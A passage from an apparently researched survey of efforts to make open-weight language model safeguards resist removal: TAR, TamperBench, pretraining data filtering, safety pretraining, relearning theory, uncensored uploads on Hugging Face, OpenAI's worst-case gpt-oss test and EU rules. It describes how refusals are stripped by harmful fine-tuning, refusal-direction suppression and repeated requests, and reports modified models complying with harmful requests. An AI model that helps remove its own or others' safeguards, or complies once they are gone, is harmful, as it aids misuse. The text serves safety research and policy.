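The theories also leave room for more durable safeguards, because they are based on particular ways of training. Experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong support teaching safe responses in many forms instead of one stock refusal. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that undoing the refusals doesn't give the model that knowledge. Two models with the same attack success rate can relearn a behaviour at different speeds, so a test of durability has to include further training.

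## Attempts to make safeguards hard to remove, and independent tests of them

Further training quickly undoes ordinary safety training, so several research teams have tried to build safeguards that last longer. Some train a finished model to withstand modification, while others change the pretraining text. Both groups have reported large gains in durability, but many of the gains shrank when other teams tested them.

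### Budget and utility

No safeguard can withstand unlimited modification, because a person who holds the weights could replace them all. A claim of tamper resistance must therefore state how much modification the safeguard can withstand, for example in training steps, examples, tokens or hours of computing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers all attackers except those who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

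A claim also needs a limit on how much utility the safeguard itself may cost, since overwriting a model with random numbers would make it perfectly tamper-resistant and useless. A similar limit applies to the modification. For a model with weights θ, the worst harm that someone can cause within a budget B, while giving up at most a share c of its utility, is

H(B, c) = max harm(m(θ)), over modifications m with cost(m) ≤ B and utility(m(θ)) ≥ (1 − c) · utility(θ).

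The safeguard resists tampering at that budget if H stays low. Researchers can also fix a level of harm and count the steps needed to reach it.

An experiment can try only some of the possible modifications, so it gives a lower bound on H. One successful modification shows that a safeguard fails at a given budget, but even a hundred unsuccessful ones don't prove that it holds, because a different learning rate or dataset might have worked.

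### Training against simulated modification

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) as the first method to give language models strong protection against fine-tuning. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round, it makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage. A second term protects utility, so overall the training minimises

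λ₁ · E[L_safety(m(θ))] + λ₂ · L_utility(θ),

where m is a simulated modification drawn at random and the two λs set the balance. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the copy after 64 steps would be very expensive, so the method assumes that a change in the original carries over unchanged to the copy.

The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. When the model was rewarded for a high training loss in the simulated modifier, which is an obvious choice, it learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps, after which the modifier recovered. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers instead rewarded the copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, which eventually held back the modifier through all 64 steps.

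They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column averages results over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table includes the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

| Subject | Safeguard | General accuracy (%) | Hazardous knowledge before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
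|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed and very little of what TAR had suppressed. But TAR also lowered the biology model's general accuracy by 12.6 points, or 30% of its margin over guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method preserves benign capabilities. TAR also failed in some tests, which the averages don't show. Those failures matter because someone trying to remove a safeguard needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the protection varied when someone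 trained an adapter instead of all the weights, or used learning rates unlike those in the simulations.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After fine-tuning, the protected model still answered an average of 63.9% of harmful HarmBench requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The protected model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation on MT-Bench, down from 8.1.

Later researchers found serious problems with TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, because it is costly and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues tested the published TAR weights in TamperBench. On MMLU-Pro, the protected model scored about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45%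 for the original model. Eight points of that drop came from incorrectly formatted answers, and the rest came from wrong answers.

### TamperBench

TamperBench is the broadest of these tests. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, six use harmful data, and one disturbs the activations without changing the weights. For each pair of model and tampering method, the researchers used an automatic search to try 40 combinations of settings, then kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

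After tampering, all 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with no special protection reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, but the six kinds that use harmful data had similar averages, from 0.76 to 0.84, so blocking any one of them would protect a model very little.

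The 10% limit is approximate because Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy on 560 questions. At that sample size, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two points, and the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points. A search that keeps the most harmful result could therefore accept some models whose true loss was slightly over the limit. The limit still excluded models that clearly exceeded it, such as a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

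Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the developers of five defences had published. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, the largest improvement that Hossain and colleagues describe. A modified TAR model is much less capable than a modified Llama, so even 0.76 probably overstates how much it could help with harmful requests. But TAR lowered the score partly by making the model worse at everything. A defence called CRL, which pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their usual values, preserved the model's utility. It reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst-case score was 0.87.

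Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 in the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, but those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after tampering. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

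The defences worked better against more limited fine-tuning. When the researchers allowed only 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful, and tuned the defences for that case, a method called Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could be of some use to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because the company controls the length of the training and can screen out most harmful examples. Against full-strength tampering, every model with the same tuned defences still had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

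### Base models and post-trained models

If safety training made a model harder to tamper with, the instruction-tuned versions should have been less harmful after tampering than their base models. This was true of Qwen3. The 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other three sizes showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3, the instruction-tuned versions became more harmful than the base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only very slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

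Part of the contrast between the Llama and Qwen results comes from the quality of the answers, which also counts toward the StrongREJECT score. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but wrote better answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen models refused more often than their base versions and wrote worse answers. So Llama's additional training seems to have made it better at answering harmful requests without making its refusals last longer, while Qwen's may have made its refusals slightly more durable. Elasticity doesn't predict opposite results in the two families.

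Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81.

### Claimed and observed durability

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences generally prove weaker in tests by other researchers than in tests by their developers. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams try to break the defences, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Dan Hendrycks, one of the two senior researchers behind TAR, is a co-author of the paper.

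One of the two figures is in training steps and the other is in examples. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, and with 16 in a batch, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. Some claims and some independent tests may therefore describe about the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues restate the contrast with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports.

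TAR shows that the gap can exist even when the step counts match. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, no more than the independent figure. The disagreement is mostly about which fine-tuning to try and how much lost utility to tolerate. Developers tend to test a defence against the kinds of modification they had in mind when they built it, and the TAR team added some of its tests after those tests had broken earlier versions of the method. An outside team that searches over settings has no reason to favour those kinds of modification. Casper and colleagues add that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage general knowledge and fluency.

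*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that TAR and one other defence against fine-tuning also failed against modifications that involve no fine-tuning. TAR lost fewer of its refusals than the other defence.

### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training text

All these defences try to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring it. Unlike gradient routing, their method keeps the hazardous text out of training.

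Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects any it classifies as hazardous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

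The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged (8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end). The weak filter used the classifier only on that final set, where it removed about 5%. Both filters therefore discarded a lot of harmless biology text, and neither tests how well the classifier would work on the full training text.

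A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side and must assign a high probability to the right answer on its own. There, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they showed less hazardous knowledge than an unfiltered model but somewhat more than a model treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. The filter did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

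To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous biology documents four times, twice with all the weights and twice with adapters, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than any of the alternatives and, by the researchers' estimate, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but produced no hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. This is consistent with the filtered models never having learned it, since Wikipedia text could uncover hidden knowledge but could hardly teach advanced virology.

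Modifying the model still costs fairly little. Each long run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how much of an obstacle collecting the training data is. In this experiment, the data already existed as a research collection.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and found that the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can find the right documents for the model could also read them directly. How much a filtered model helps such a person with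 a long, difficult task remains untested.

O'Brien and colleagues tried and failed to strengthen the effect by training models on hazardous documents rewritten to contain false information. They expected a model that had learned false information to be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. Relearning became slightly slower, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores before any fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that these documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

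### Building refusal into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) aimed to use pretraining to teach a model to refuse, rather than to keep it ignorant. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. The researchers left the safest pages unchanged and had a language model rewrite moderately harmful ones with context and warnings. They turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into essays on why the behaviour is wrong. They also scattered a special warning tag through unsafe text so the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

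All versions then received ordinary safety training and refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | ASR after harmless fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Safest pages only | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
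| With refusals added | 25.1 |
| With moral essays added | 20.0 |
| With warning tags added | 8.4 |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result, but they measured something different. SafeLM's score depends on whether the model goes along with a request, even one it lacks the knowledge to fulfil. Casper and colleagues, two of whom led the *Deep Ignorance* study, make a similar distinction. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole field of science makes a safeguard more durable, but filtering for toxicity or refusal doesn't.

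*Safety Pretraining* tested fine-tuning only on harmless data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, also fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples. The ASRs of SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining both rose above 75%. SafeLM's ASR still exceeded 60% when it used its own procedure for choosing words, which avoids continuations likely to produce the warning tag. Anyone running a downloaded copy could switch that procedure off. Li, Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they reported that it failed the same test.

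The rival method inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. This behavior lasts when the provider controls both the fine-tuning and the way the model runs, with an attack success rate of zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without that control, as when a developer releases the weights, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%, respectively.

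SafeLM did better in a milder test. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) used a modification that suppresses refusals without further training. The SafeLM version with every ingredient still refused most harmful requests, while versions with fewer ingredients, such as rewritten pages alone, lost many of their refusals. The study used only 50 harmful requests and shares an author with *Safety Pretraining*. The same modification had no effect on a Qwen3 model, although Hossain and colleagues easily made models in that family harmful by other means. Combining several kinds of training text probably spreads refusal more widely through the network, but this test doesn't establish how widely.

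### When safe text teaches something unsafe

Filtering can also fail when a model infers the missing facts from the remaining data. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this by training small models from scratch on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but treated naming a drug in answer to a question about how to cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every harmful example. After ordinary safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of the harmful questions, because it had learned from the acceptable statements to infer a drug from its effect.

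Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the figure close to zero. It also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%, since much of the useful medical knowledge was in the same sentences. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* resembles this broader removal. It may have avoided a similar loss because advanced virology is a small and fairly self-contained part of the knowledge a general model needs. Filtering would presumably remove more useful knowledge in subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders rely on the same facts.

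### Missing information and the speed of relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model is not always slow to learn something it has no information about, contrary to the intuition that makes filtering appealing. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another.

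Their proof uses a very small model. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is abX, where a and b are its two weights. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its slope with respect to a is (ab − 1)b = −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. If the developer instead releases the model with a = 0 and b = 0, the output is still always 0, but both slopes are zero, so ordinary training never changes the weights. The amount of information in the output therefore does not determine how quickly the model can relearn.

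So a developer can't infer from missing information alone that relearning will take more than one step. The proof doesn't show that filtered language models relearn quickly. The small model could relearn quickly because its input was already in exactly the right form for the task, and a model that has never read about virology may be much less prepared. Rosati and colleagues describe the result as a limit on guarantees and accept that filtering can be useful.

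A second example shows that relearning speed can differ even when the information is fully present. The model is a single number θ, which starts at zero, and its loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². It trains on ten examples, one per step, at a learning rate of 0.5. One example is harmful and has the label 1, and the other nine have the label 0. Each step moves θ halfway to the current label.

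If the harmful example comes last, θ stays at 0 for nine steps and then jumps to 0.5. The loss on the harmful example is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. If it comes first, θ jumps to 0.5 and the nine later examples halve it each time, which leaves about 0.001 and a loss of 0.499. Now someone retrains the model on the harmful example at a rate of 0.1. Every step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the loss shrinks by a factor of 0.9² = 0.81. To get below a threshold of 0.1 takes

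- 2 steps if the example came last, as 0.125 × 0.81² = 0.082;
- 8 steps if it came first, as 0.499 × 0.81⁸ = 0.092.

The weights contain the same information either way. If the harmful label had been −1, θ would have ended up negative, so the sign of θ always reveals the label. A model that had never seen the harmful example would start from a loss of 0.5 and would also need 8 steps. So in this example, early exposure followed by enough other training gives the same protection as filtering. Rosati and colleagues found a similar tendency in a small language model with 160 million parameters, which generally relearned a task faster if it had been trained on that task later.

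### A retest of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then experimented on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Many different sets of weights can make a network compute exactly the same outputs, but fine-tuning can be faster from one set than from another, as with the two-weight model. The researchers rewrote the weights of the strongly filtered and unfiltered models without changing their outputs. They fine-tuned each version on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested it on another 100.

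| Model | Weights | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| | Rewritten | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| | Rewritten | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

With the released weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. Once its weights were rewritten, it learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent advantage of filtering came from how the weights happened to express the model.

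That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The experiment ran each version three times, changing only the order of the examples. It tested only one budget, 293 steps, which is about a thirtieth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. With 100 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five points. On those new questions, the rewritten filtered model still ended six points below the unfiltered one.

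The comparison is also uneven. Rosati and colleagues argue that a safeguard is only as good as its fastest-learning version, because someone modifying the model can choose that version. But they sped up only the filtered model. They tried the unfiltered model only as released and in a slower-learning version, so nobody knows how fast it could have learned.

Another problem is that the retest used the whole WMDP-Bio set, including the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as guessable. A model that learned only to choose the longest answer would score about 46%, close to the filtered model's score with its released weights. Some of what the models learned in 293 steps may therefore have been how to guess the answers, which filtering was never meant to prevent.

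The retest undermines a claim of durability based on one set of weights and one way of fine-tuning them. It does not show how much of the advantage over 10,000 steps would remain if both models started from their fastest versions and were tested only on questions that require knowledge of biology.

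## Released models: modified copies, developers' tests and the law

All 21 open-weight models in TamperBench became much more harmful after researchers tampered with them. People outside research laboratories modify models in similar ways, and many publish the results. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Many were still there in November, when Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the count in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

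### What a count of modified models can show

The count shows that removing safeguards is common and that many people publish the result. They do this to recent, large models too. In November, the site had modified versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, all from Chinese developers.

The figure is a poor measure of how many different models people have modified. An uploader can publish one modified model in several sizes or file formats, each with its own entry. Uploaders also choose their own labels, so some labelled models may still refuse many harmful requests. One uploader reports that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, but nobody else seems to have checked this. The count leaves out copies that people keep private. It also leaves out most models that lost their refusals by accident, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments with ordinary data, because their owners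 may not know that anything has changed.

Inferring use or harm from the count is even harder. A published model may have no users, or its users may be researchers, novelists or criminals. According to its creators, one modified GLM-5.3 produced working ransomware in their tests. That would be evidence of what the model can do, but the claim comes from people promoting it and doesn't show that anyone has used the model to attack a real target.

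Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, since its creator may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. But Stokel-Walker found other similarly advertised models on the site, and the same uploader still offered the files of another modified GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

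Enforcing the policy more strictly would mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model themselves, and it wouldn't delete the copies they already have. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, said he felt torn about whether modified models should be available.

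### The safety gap

A modified model can do only as much harm as its abilities allow. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organization FAR.AI, therefore measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. They studied Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

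A direct test would ask for help with real attacks and have experts grade the answers, but publishing such a test could itself be dangerous. The researchers used an estimate instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Models rarely refuse its questions because most are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The researchers had another language model write 1,111 such questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They measured both accuracy and compliance before and after removing the safeguards by either fine-tuning the model or suppressing its refusal direction.

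The biology results for Llama-3 show why the gap can grow with size. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these figures. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. If the score is accuracy times compliance, then at 95% compliance the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only those would have missed almost all of the increase.

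The estimate probably understates how much more the large models know. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so the smallest model had at most 30 points of real knowledge and the largest had 60. Some of the biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone, so the smallest model may know even less. But the formula ignores the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. Suppressing the refusal direction barely lowered them. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as it is at the harmless questions in WMDP. If it is worse at them, the estimate is too high.

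Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5, but they caution that two model families aren't enough to show a general rule. They also had to use a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model and could modify it only by fine-tuning.

For someone deciding whether to publish a model, the score without safeguards is more useful than the gap, which shows how much a test of the intact model would understate that score. A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe to release. A very capable model with no safeguards would have a gap of zero, because there would be nothing to remove.

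### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could.

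The model's developers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They took this attacker's role and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, with hacking exercises.

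According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

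On a biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so testing only the released version would have understated what the model could do. The modified model still fell short of the experts on a test of debugging laboratory protocols.

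Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with a closed model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

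The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. On the hardest exercises, which simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

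### What the test could and could not settle

OpenAI's approach doesn't require proof that refusals will last, because removing them can't create a severe risk of the kind tested if the model isn't dangerous enough without them. The approach gives much stronger evidence than a low attack success rate (ASR), but only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that adding hazardous text back through more pretraining might have improved the model further. People can also keep working on a released model for years, using methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

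The researchers didn't give the other open models in the comparison the same training as gpt-oss. They point out that this underestimates what those models could do, so the additional risk from gpt-oss would be smaller than it appears.

A more serious weakness is that comparing each release with earlier ones lets total risk rise gradually. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the last, the final model is 20 points better than the model that preceded the ten, though no single release was a large step. The researchers warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

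They also found little benefit from limiting biology in the pretraining data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This is consistent with the evidence that data filtering can be durable, because O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their strong filter flagged, and a model can learn a great deal from half the documents on a subject.

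### Releases in 2026

It is unclear whether any developer repeated all of OpenAI's test in 2026. Meta made the largest American release of the autumn on 15 October, when it published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's risk framework.

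The extra training is weak evidence about the safety of modified copies, because fine-tuning easily undoes such training. Meeting the thresholds would be strong evidence if Meta had tested the model without its refusals. Meta's case for the hosted version can't simply be applied to downloaded copies, because its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) attributes the acceptable level of risk partly to deployment safeguards. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out any safeguard that isn't in the weights.

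The Chinese company Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model that it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. The company first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. It published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

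Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, then tested the published model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker adds that the model exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. This work resembles OpenAI's test, but it came too late to affect the release.

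Governments have tested some models before their weights were due to be published. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, shortly before the developer's announced date for publishing the weights. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

A capability test can come close to a worst-case test if the model rarely refuses. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, refusals barely interfered with testing two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When V4-Pro declined a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply. However, OpenAI had put substantial resources into improving performance, while AISI made no special effort to do so and says its results are probably slight underestimates.

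### Who can undo or restore alignment

A developer can release a model's weights for download, offer a fine-tuning service or host the model. Customers of a fine-tuning service supply training data, and the provider runs the training on its own servers. Users of a hosted model can only send it requests.

| | Downloadable weights | Fine-tuning service | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the safeguards | Anyone with a copy | The provider, and customers through their data | The provider |
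| Who can repair them | The holder of each copy | The provider | The provider |
| Who can monitor use | Whoever runs the copy | The provider | The provider |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

Safety training is technically reversible in all three cases. For example, OpenAI had a version of o3 without refusals for its own research, although the public could use o3 only as a hosted model. Hosting a model changes who has the opportunity to reverse its training. Users can still look for jailbreaks, but the provider can respond to them. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Anthropic, for instance, automatically looks for signs of hacking or biological weapons work in users' requests and can close accounts.

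A fine-tuning service lets customers influence a model's weights without giving them the file. Screening out harmful examples isn't enough, because even ordinary data can weaken refusals, but the provider can also test the fine-tuned model and repair it before anyone uses it.

Each downloaded copy of a model's weights is a file that works without any contact with the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but existing copies stay unchanged, and people who want the old behaviour can keep those copies or modify the new version. Taking the original off a website only prevents downloads from that site. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts this with a hosted model, which its developer can update, restrict or withdraw while seeing what people use it for.

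Some people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can add filters or refuse customers. These controls help against casual misuse but don't affect someone who runs the model on their own hardware. The same is true of a safety adapter that comes as a separate file.

### How the law treats a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

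Removing safeguards takes far less than that. In the most demanding fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens on a model that had learned from 550 billion. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens when the model stays the same, so the modification took about

305 million / 550 billion = 0.06%

of the original computation. A third would have been 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as many. Their model is too small for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but the proportion would be even lower for a larger model trained on more text. Suppressing refusals with a hundred examples takes a tiny fraction of this, and suppressing the refusal direction involves no training at all.

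The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safety. The threshold makes more sense as a measure of new capability, since a company that uses a third of the original computation has probably built something substantially different. The Commission also had good reason not to impose a provider's duties on every small business that adapts a model. Someone could argue that removing a dangerous model's refusals meets the general test because it significantly changes the model's systemic risk, even though it takes far less computation than the indicative threshold. The threshold makes that argument harder, and the duties would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous uploader anyway.

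In practice, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk, whether or not the weights are public.

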